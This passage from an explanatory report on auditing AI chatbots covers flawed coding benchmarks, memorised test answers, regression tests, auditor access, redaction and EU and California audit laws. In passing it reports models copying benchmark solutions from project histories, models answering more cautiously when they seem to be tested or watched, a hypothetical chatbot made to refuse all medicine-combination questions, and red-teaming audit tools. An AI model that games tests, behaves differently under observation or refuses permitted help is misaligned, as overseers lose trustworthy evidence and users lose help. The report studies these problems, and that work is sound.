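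No dataset came close to reproducing the users' ranking of the six systems. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The highest value was 0.33, which means that the dataset put 10 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order as the users did. A random ranking would do at least that well nearly a quarter of the time.

Even combined, the datasets explained only about 30% of the variation in users' preferences. Two datasets had a significant positive association with those preferences. One tested spoken question answering, with questions that a system could answer from a written transcript. The other tested guessing a speaker's age, but every model did worse than chance, so that dataset probably didn't measure a useful skill.

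The simplest system won, although it didn't come first on any type of task in the benchmarks. It converted speech to text and passed it to a small text model, Llama 3 8B. Many of the benchmark tasks involved recognising accents, sarcasm or emotion, while the participants mostly asked ordinary questions such as what a galaxy is. When they explained their votes, they most often mentioned the answer's level of detail. The benchmarks may have measured what they were meant to, but not what these users cared about.

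Six systems are too few to establish how well any one benchmark predicts preferences in general. The participants were also paid volunteers in the US who asked one question at a time, which may have favoured systems that make a good first impression over those that are useful for months. They were choosing the answer they liked rather than looking for dangerous ones.

### The same model in two settings

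Testing a model directly is not the same as testing the pharmacy's chatbot, and Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) apply this point to benchmarks in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. In their example, one medical system passes a question about drug interactions straight to the model, while the other first makes the model ask about medications and allergies. They write a deployed system's behaviour as

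*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model, *S* is everything built around it, such as the system prompt and tools, and *C* is the setting, including its users. A test of *M* alone can't determine *B* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference.

They tested this by giving three models four sets of instructions and collecting 180 transcripts. One set, which told the model to help users check its answers, raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A company therefore can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

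Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 benchmarks related to alignment (broadly, whether a model does what people want). None measured whether an answer helped users verify it. The medical trial suggests that this matters, since participants often failed to recognise the correct suggestions. But 16 is a tiny share of all benchmarks, so others may measure it.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Benchmark items are often flawed, although those discussed so far have been sound. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and passes if the new code satisfies hidden tests.

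OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

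The 59.4% of examined problems amounts to 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, slightly above the best score at the time, 80.9%. Flaws in the benchmark therefore caused at least some of the remaining failures. Because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, the audit was unlikely to find tests so lenient that they accept wrong solutions.

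OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

The best model had already reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% were sound, so the model must have passed some broken ones. This may be because some tests accepted incomplete work, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the tasks, or because the model cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

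Faults like these are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that reads a task's instructions, software environment and scoring rules, then reports any faults with evidence and a suggested repair. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the 34,285 tasks it checked, which came from 168 benchmarks.

| Type of benchmark | Tasks with a major fault |
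|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |
| Medical | 41.5% |
| Science | 25.7% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 13.2% |

Safety benchmarks may do badly because the right response is harder to define than the answer to an arithmetic problem. About half of their faults concerned scoring, including unreliable judge models and incomplete rubrics.

The agent makes mistakes too. When human experts checked 56 of the major faults it reported, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If that 73% held for all the major faults, the overall figure would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. But the agent also missed 7 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed.

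Wang and colleagues report that removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty, since removing any set of difficult tasks would also raise the average. Removing the flagged tasks also changed the models' rankings, which is more worrying because people often use benchmarks to choose between models.

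These faults also weaken the limit on the failure rate. If 42% of the pharmacy's 500 questions could not reveal a dangerous answer, the clean result would rest on about 290 questions, and the limit would rise from 0.6% to about 1%.

### When the model has seen the answers

A model can do well on a public benchmark because the questions and answers were in its training data. OpenAI suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's researchers considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a detail from the software's release notes, and the model mentioned that detail in its reasoning.

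In an interactive audit, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solution to each problem and up to 15 turns to find out whether a target model remembered it. GPT-5 could change its approach after every answer, and a judge model rated how much the target revealed. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't told the target too much.

All three targets, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced details of some problems or solutions. In one published example, GPT-5.2 received a hint that contained most of the problem's description, so it could have worked out much of the solution without having memorised it. In another, Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's identifier and still produced the exact change, which is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

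These examples, like the auditor's five dangerous answers, show that the problem exists but not how common it is. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 solutions each model remembered or how much doing so raised its score.

An auditor's new probes avoid this problem because the target can't have memorised them. The target may have been trained on similar questions, though, and it may still detect that it is being tested. If the auditor publishes the probes, they can end up in the next model's training data.

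### What benchmarks still do better

A benchmark can still be a good substitute for asking users, but someone has to check this for each kind of system. Li and colleagues point out that popular benchmarks for text models, including MMLU, have correlated with users' preferences at above 0.8. The best figure in their own audio study, on a comparable measure, was 0.49.

Benchmarks also make it much easier to test many models. Participants in the audio study cost little, at $2.50 for ten votes or about $1,900 in total, but adding a seventh system to the same design would take another 3,000 votes. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, about 5,100 reviews in total, but nobody has to repeat those reviews for each new model.

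Giving models the same test items doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on only the 484 problems that the research group could validate on its own systems. In February 2026, Epoch also substantially upgraded the software it uses to run the models, so a higher score after that date might not mean a better model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ran every model in the same setup instead of using each developer's own software. This makes the comparison fairer, though some models might do better with the software their developers designed for them.

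A fixed test can also catch side effects that an auditor isn't looking for. Suppose the pharmacy responds to the warfarin finding by telling its chatbot to refuse any question about combining medicines. An auditor who checks only for dangerous advice will see an improvement, but the 500-question benchmark, if it gives credit for useful answers, will show that the chatbot has become less helpful.

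### Fixed tasks with interaction

Interactive tests are becoming more common without replacing static ones. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share with interactive tests rose from 9.5% to 28.2%, while the share with a fixed set of tasks stayed at about 95%. In 2026, nearly nine in ten of the interactive benchmarks also had fixed tasks.

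An AI model assigned these labels, and nobody measured their accuracy. The rise in interaction would remain even if up to 5% of the labels in each period were wrong.

Asuka-Bench, one of the paper's examples, combines static and interactive testing. Every model starts with the same 50 web-development tasks, but the agent gets feedback on its website and can revise it, so the later steps depend on what the model does. The medical trial had a similar design, with fixed scenarios and free conversation.

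*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can ask for the information they need. A model reads a short, puzzling story and has 20 turns to work out the hidden explanation. In each turn it can propose a solution or ask a question, which a judge model answers with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant".

None of the six models solved any of the 46 puzzles without asking questions, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen puzzles that require it. When allowed to ask questions, the best model solved 30.4% and the worst 4.3%. The second-best solved 17.4%, only six puzzles fewer than the best, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Grok 4.1 Fast was both a tested model and the judge, which could have affected its result.

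Interaction made less difference in another of their tests, where models had to recreate a web page from an incomplete description. Over 20 rounds of feedback, Grok's score rose from 53.2 to 57.1 and Kimi K2's from 48.9 to 49.0. Adding conversation to a benchmark is worthwhile only if it tests something a single answer wouldn't.

These interactive benchmarks aren't audits, because the model under test asks the questions and nobody revises the tasks after a surprising answer. They can compare how well models gather information, but an auditor still has to look for failures the designers didn't anticipate.

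### Turning a finding into a regression test

Once an auditor has found a failure, the developer can turn it into a fixed test. Programmers call this a regression test, because it checks whether an old fault has returned. For the warfarin finding, it could work like this:

1. Save the prompt that caused the failure, with any earlier messages, the system prompt and the settings.
2. Write down what counts as a failure, in words that a second person can apply.
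3. Add rewordings and closely related questions, such as the same question about another painkiller with the same risk.
4. Add questions to which the right answer is reassuring, so that a chatbot can't pass by refusing everything.
5. Run the whole set on the current version before changing anything, then on every new version.

The baseline in the fifth step has to come from fresh runs, not the ones that exposed the failure. Otherwise the failure rate could fall on the second test even if nobody fixed anything.

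The developer also has to decide how many runs to do. Suppose the chatbot originally gave the dangerous answer 15% of the time, and the new version passes if it gives 20 safe answers in a row.

| True failure rate of the new version | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 15% (no improvement) | 4% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 82% |

The test will usually catch a fix that did nothing, but a version that still fails in 5% of runs has more than a one-in-three chance of passing. To be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 runs without a failure. That is practical for one dangerous answer but could be too many runs to repeat for hundreds of minor ones, so the developer should save the longest tests for the most serious failures.

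Training on the saved prompts may fix the chatbot's answers to those prompts only. The auditor should therefore keep some of the rewordings private and compare pass rates on the shared and private prompts. If the chatbot passes 95% of the shared prompts and 60% of the private ones, it has probably learned to answer the shared prompts without learning what they were meant to teach about warfarin.

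If a company has saved 60 old audit failures as tests and its chatbot now passes 57, it has evidence that most known faults haven't returned. The 95% pass rate isn't an estimate of how safe the chatbot is for customers, because the tests over-represent whatever the auditors happened to investigate and give no information about failures that nobody has found.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues argue that developers should keep checking and repairing benchmarks, much as they do with software, and regression tests need the same maintenance. If medical guidance changes, for example, a correct new answer could fail an old test. Someone then has to update the expected answer and rescore the earlier versions, as with any change of criterion.

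## What do outside auditors and regulators need from these tools?

A pharmacy that wants to turn a dangerous answer into a regression test can look up its chatbot's system prompt and rerun any version it has kept, but an outside auditor usually can't do either. The auditor may also have to explain the finding to a regulator, a judge or a journalist who has never used an auditing tool. Better prompts and scoring do little to solve these problems.

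### Plenty of tools for measuring, few for the rest

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners, including journalists, academics, government staff and technology company employees, from 24 organisations. They also collected 390 tools for auditing AI systems of all kinds, counting checklists and guides as well as software, and sorted them into seven stages of an audit.

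| Stage | What the tools are for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Deciding what to audit against | 184 |
| Performance analysis | Measuring and explaining a system's behaviour | 116 |
| Harms discovery | Choosing which systems and harms to investigate | 43 |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence outside the company's own interfaces | 42 |
| Advocacy | Pressing for change after an audit | 13 |
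| Transparency infrastructure | Getting controlled access to a company's models and data | 12 |
| Communication | Presenting the results to a wider audience | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools belong to several stages. The paper's overview table gives slightly higher counts for most stages, but the pattern is the same.

Standards tools are the largest group, with 184, but they are less useful than that number suggests. Of these, 75 are statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% of the 184 include any code or data. An auditor can't work out what to measure from a statement that AI should be fair. One interviewee from a civil society group asked, "What are we auditing for?", having noticed legislators adopting the language of audits.

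Both communication tools are for visualising datasets. Ojewale and colleagues found databases of AI incidents but no registry of audit reports. The databases mostly record harm that has already happened, often from second-hand accounts. An auditor who catches one pharmacy's chatbot giving bad advice about warfarin therefore has no obvious place to check whether somebody has found the same fault in another pharmacy's chatbot.

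They also found nothing designed for cleaning and organising audit data, although a government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and how to get useful measures from them.

The search behind these counts ended in September 2023, so it missed nearly all the tools for auditing chatbots, such as HAAC, which drafts reports, and Docent, which organises transcripts. It also covered mostly English-language tools from Western organisations. The counts don't measure the tools' quality, and the 116 ways of measuring performance may include many near-duplicates. The interviews are better evidence of what auditors lack, though the researchers found many of the interviewees through their own professional contacts.

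### What four practitioners wanted from HAAC

A company that receives an audit has to decide what to fix. In a second study of HAAC, Park and colleagues spent about an hour with each of four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online shopping. The practitioners tried one or two attacks themselves, read some of the students' reports, and listed what they would want to learn from a summary of all the reports. They then looked for that information in HAAC's dashboard.

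The dashboard groups the students' attempts by attack strategy, type of failure or type of product. It shows the number of attempts in each group, so a practitioner can distinguish three failures in 40 attempts from three in three. The practitioner can also open a group to read the conversations, including those in which the attack didn't work.

The four practitioners wanted to start in different places. One went to the category with the most failures and asked whether the model was at fault or the company had left out a filter. Another began with privacy, fairness and policy failures, because her team would escalate those even if they were rare. A third wanted to know who had taken part in the audit and what the label "safety" covered. The fourth put severity ahead of frequency. A tool that ranked the findings by a single score would have put them in the wrong order for most of these practitioners.

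They also expected to retest findings. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a fix "to reproduce the same conditions". Another described a regular cycle of testing, fixing, rerunning and comparing. Park and colleagues conclude that the record should include the goal of the attack, the sequence of probes, the basis for the verdict, and the versions of both the target and the auditing agents.

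The versions of the auditing agents matter because a change in the Detector can look like a change in the target. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 10% of a set of questions both before and after an attempted fix, but somebody replaces the Detector between the two tests. If the new Detector misses more of those answers than the old one did, the fix will appear to have worked.

| | Share of failures it flags | Share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags | Answers flagged in total |
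|---|---|---|---|
| Old Detector | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
| New Detector | 60% | 1% | 6.9% |

The number of flags falls by half even though the fix did nothing. To avoid mistaking this drop for an improvement, the auditor can also run the new Detector on the old transcripts, so that both sets are checked with the same Detector. This works only if the tool has kept the full transcripts.

The practitioners had other doubts about the agents. They wanted to know when the Scenario Generator's attack strategies were last updated, and one worried that generated prompts "converge upon averages". Another said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents."

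Four practitioners who all evaluated AI as part of their jobs in one industry can't represent everyone who reads audits. Regulators might ask for different things. The reports the practitioners read also had doubtful labels, since many students seem to have copied the Detector's verdicts. The dashboard lets a practitioner check the conversation behind a label, but its totals are unreliable if the labels are.

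### What each kind of access can establish

An employee who wants to rerun an attack after a fix needs only a good record, but an outsider also needs access. The table uses invented findings to show what an auditor could establish about the pharmacy's chatbot with each of three kinds of access.

| Access | A finding it can support | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public chat window | The chatbot said that ibuprofen was safe with warfarin in 6 of 40 conversations | Which model answered, and why |
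| A research interface with logs and settings | The dangerous answers stop when the auditor deletes an instruction to keep customers happy | How many customers have received this advice |
| Records and staff inside the company | 400 customers received it, and the pharmacy's own testers had reported the problem before launch | Whether the company withheld anything |

Unlike deeper access, the public chat window requires no invitation and lets auditors test the product that customers use. One journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access "can actually be a trap" because it shows so little, whereas a system's outputs are how it affects people's lives. Another interviewee complained that companies mostly let in people willing to say nice things about the technology.

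But auditing without permission can be risky. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that collected data from volunteers. Facebook initially suggested that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission had forced it to act, but backtracked after the commission called this inaccurate. American auditors also worry that breaking a website's terms of service could get them prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. The same journalist called the amount of legal work behind a single tool "insane". An auditing tool that creates test accounts or collects data automatically can put its users in legal danger.

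A research interface removes much of this risk, but the company controls the interface. For-profit companies built 75% of the transparency tools in the collection, compared with 19% of the tools for independent data collection. Interviewees said companies often left out details such as the model version or how they had sampled the data. Applicants for access often also have to explain what they plan to study, which gives the company time to prepare.

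The journalist's ideal was a law requiring platforms to offer an "inspectability API", a standard interface through which researchers could test different user profiles and locations. For a chatbot, the interface would also need to let auditors keep the model version fixed, change the system prompt and write the opening words of an answer. The most successful techniques in AuditBench depended on this sort of control. Auditors would still have to send some of the same prompts through the public chat window, because the research interface might not run the system that customers use.

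Another reason to keep testing as an ordinary customer is that the pharmacy's chatbot may answer more cautiously if a research account identifies its owner as a safety auditor. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

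Auditors need inside access to learn what the company knew and how it decided to release the product. Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. METR's investigators at OpenAI had a vast number of transcripts but couldn't run the internal model that had produced most of them.

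### What the company may remove

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

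Chiodo opposes any right to redact, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Their concern is reasonable because the categories are broad. For example, the pharmacy could argue that its system prompt is proprietary and redact the instruction that caused the dangerous answers.

A tool can make redactions visible in the published report, though it can't determine what a company may keep secret. The report could mark each redaction with its length, the reason for it and the person who approved it. It could also print a hash of the missing passage, so that a regulator with the full version could confirm that nobody had changed the passage. The auditor would need to add a long random string to the passage before hashing it, and give the regulator that string too. Otherwise readers could uncover a short passage by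 hashing likely guesses until one matched.

### Grading the audit

Someone told only that a chatbot passed an audit can't tell whether the auditor used the public chat window for two weeks or worked inside the company for a year. AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent audits of leading AI companies, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences clear. The lowest, AAL-1, covers time-limited audits of particular systems. The highest, AAL-4, requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

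Near the bottom of such a scale, an auditor might get a test account for two weeks and trust the pharmacy's assurance that customers get the same chatbot. At the top, the auditor would have to confirm this independently, and again after every update. A good log can't replace that confirmation, because it can prove only what the test account's chatbot replied.

The levels describe the audit, not the product. A dangerous chatbot could receive a thorough audit, and a company could advertise a high level while saying little about the findings. A tool that exports a report should therefore show what access the auditor had beside each result, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on what the company told the auditor.

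AVERI also wants audits to examine the whole company, not just one of its systems. Interactive tools can help with only part of that, because probing a model doesn't reveal, for example, whether managers overruled the safety team.

### What the law requires

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, which developers can adapt to many uses. The Commission can do this to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, or when the documents a provider has supplied aren't enough to judge whether it is following the law. It may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses access can be fined. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

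Article 92 is therefore fairly specific about access, but it doesn't prescribe a test, a tool or a form of record. It leaves the detailed arrangements to later rules.

California has passed two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813, became law in September 2026 and requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by January 2028 for choosing and regulating "independent verification organisations". These organisations must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also convene working groups on standards, and each organisation will eventually have to report every year to the agency and the Legislature.

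An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have gone further by having a new state commission write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for more advanced safety. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed amendments in August that removed both the commission and the duty to write those standards. The law still provides for approved verification organisations, but according to BSA's letter, the amendments made clear that no developer has to hire one to operate in California.

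A still earlier version gave companies a reason to seek certification. If a certified AI system injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. But this would also have encouraged companies to seek the most lenient certifier.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' summary, auditors may not take a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if another interest or relationship would likely impair their independence. They also may not punish employees for whistleblowing. The agency can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the registry.

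An earlier version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to sign and date their reports, avoid material misrepresentations, and keep the documents needed to demonstrate the basis of a result for at least ten years, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. For the warfarin finding, those documents would presumably include the transcripts, the criterion for failure and the human labels. By then the model will probably be out of service, so nobody will be able to check the finding by asking the chatbot again, and the software that made the log may no longer run. An auditor who expects questions that late should also save the record in a format that people can read without the tool.

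### What California's experts recommended

After a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked real websites, Governor Gavin Newsom asked four outside experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The resulting report, published in November 2026, proposes that the state set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the proposal, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

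The proposals cover evidence in more detail than either of the new laws does. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. These requirements will be binding only if the Legislature passes them.

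| Measure | Status | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | In force | The Commission's right to access and evaluate models | Test methods and the form of the evidence |
| SB 813 | Passed, with a deadline of January 2028 | A state system for designating verifiers | Metrics and methods |
| AB 1405 | Passed | A registry and rules on independence | Which tools auditors should use |
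| November 2026 report | Proposal | Compulsory testing and unredacted findings for regulators | The tests, which verifiers would design |

Lawmakers have good reason not to write particular tools into law, because a measure such as attack success rate depends heavily on how many times the auditor tries. But a verifier who can choose any method can choose an easy one. A participant from a large technology company suggested a compromise to Ojewale and colleagues, in which regulators would state a legal minimum, describe practical ways to meet it, and add best practices for those who want to do more. The minimum might be that another auditor must be able to check every finding. The practical guidance could then list model versions, prompts and repeated runs, and regulators could update it without changing the law.

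Two of the November proposals would put particular pressure on investigators. The first would shorten the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR's team spent six days on site and still called its conclusions preliminary. Within 48 hours, a company could probably report what happened but not reliably explain why. Its tools should make it easy to preserve records immediately and add to the account later without overwriting the original.

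The other is the shutdown power. As UA.News describes it, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to act on the evidence within hours and then defend it against the company's experts. Since a judge model's score wouldn't be enough for that, they would need the transcript, proof of which system produced it, and a person who could explain the verdict.

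### Who pays the auditor

Most of these schemes depend on auditors being able to report bad news without risking their access to AI companies. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR acknowledged at a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

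Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. AB 1405 addresses job offers and other conflicts of interest, but probably not this one. The earlier version of the bill explicitly allowed auditors to accept payment for the audit itself.

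Reformers have proposed several ways to weaken the company's hold over its auditor.

| Proposal | What it would prevent | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments pay auditors from a shared fund | Rewarding a lenient auditor with more money | Choose the auditor and restrict access |
| The state assigns auditors to companies | Choosing a lenient auditor | Restrict access |
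| Several auditors get the same access as the company's safety staff | Giving a favoured auditor better access | Influence what they publish |
| Auditors keep full editorial control | Changing or blocking the report | Choose who gets the contract |

These proposals complement each other, though none closes every gap. Anthropic has endorsed the shared fund, and California's report suggests considering state assignment. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter calling for editorial control and equal access. Editorial control is a practical concern, since one practitioner in the study by Ojewale and colleagues said that audit results had been blocked from publication.

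Compulsory audits could create a different problem. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. An auditor who searches hard for failures would then seem unreasonable beside one who only runs a standard test. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their work so that others can judge its quality. For an interactive audit, the shared work would have to include the abandoned probes and the number of runs, because a short list of failures could mean either that the model is safe or that the auditor didn't search thoroughly.

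Auditors who work inside a company get closer to its staff as well as its records. Chiodo points out that people who go for Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. If an auditor keeps a timestamped record of each verdict, others can see whether a finding was softened over time, though they can't tell from the record whether friendship or better evidence was the reason.

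Auditors can also depend on a company for their tools. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for example, relied on $400,000 of free credits from the company, which few independent groups could have paid for. California's report recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to help fund a public computing project called CalCompute. Auditors might benefit if they could use CalCompute, but the surcharge makes more sense if audits are compulsory, because if they remain voluntary, only the companies that agree to an audit would pay it.

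The software itself needs similar scrutiny. About 30% of the performance analysis tools that Ojewale and colleagues collected were proprietary, compared with 22% of all the tools. If a company disputes a score and the auditor can't show how the software calculated it, the auditor may be unable to defend it. Open-source code lets both sides check the calculation, although an otherwise open tool can still rely on a closed judge model that runs on a company's servers.

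### Tools for people who aren't auditors

An audit of a general-purpose chatbot may require knowledge of medicine, privacy, cybersecurity and many other subjects. Chiodo argues that the audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. That would help auditors question the developers' work, but it wouldn't show them how customers use the product. For example, someone who takes warfarin may ask what to take for a sore back without mentioning the warfarin, instead of asking whether it is safe with ibuprofen.

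The practitioners Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted to involve the people a system affects, partly because those people anticipate different harms. The researchers found quite a few tools for reporting incidents, but fewer for finding affected people and working with them. Several interviewees warned against involving affected people just for show, and said they should be paid fairly and have real influence on the system's development.

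The University of Glasgow leads Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), a project with this aim. Its workbench is for people without training in AI, including those who use an AI system or are affected by its decisions.

Such a tool has to separate knowledge of the subject from technical knowledge of testing models. A pharmacist can recognise dangerous advice, and a patient can write a realistic question, without knowing what a temperature setting or a confidence interval is. The tool can let them write probes and record verdicts in their own words, while a specialist handles the settings and repeats the runs. If it also offers suggestions, it should do so after people have tried their own ideas, because some students in HAAC's first study began to imitate the AI's prompts. A patient who did the same would lose the perspective that made their help valuable.

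Regulators need the same separation when they read the results. One of the practitioners described a communication gap between engineers and the legal and compliance staff. A report on the pharmacy could open with a sentence that anyone can understand: in six of 40 conversations, the chatbot told the customer that ibuprofen was safe to take with warfarin. Engineers could follow one link from that sentence to the prompt, the settings and the 95% interval of 7% to 29%, and lawyers could follow another to the six answers and the pharmacist's reasons for calling them dangerous.
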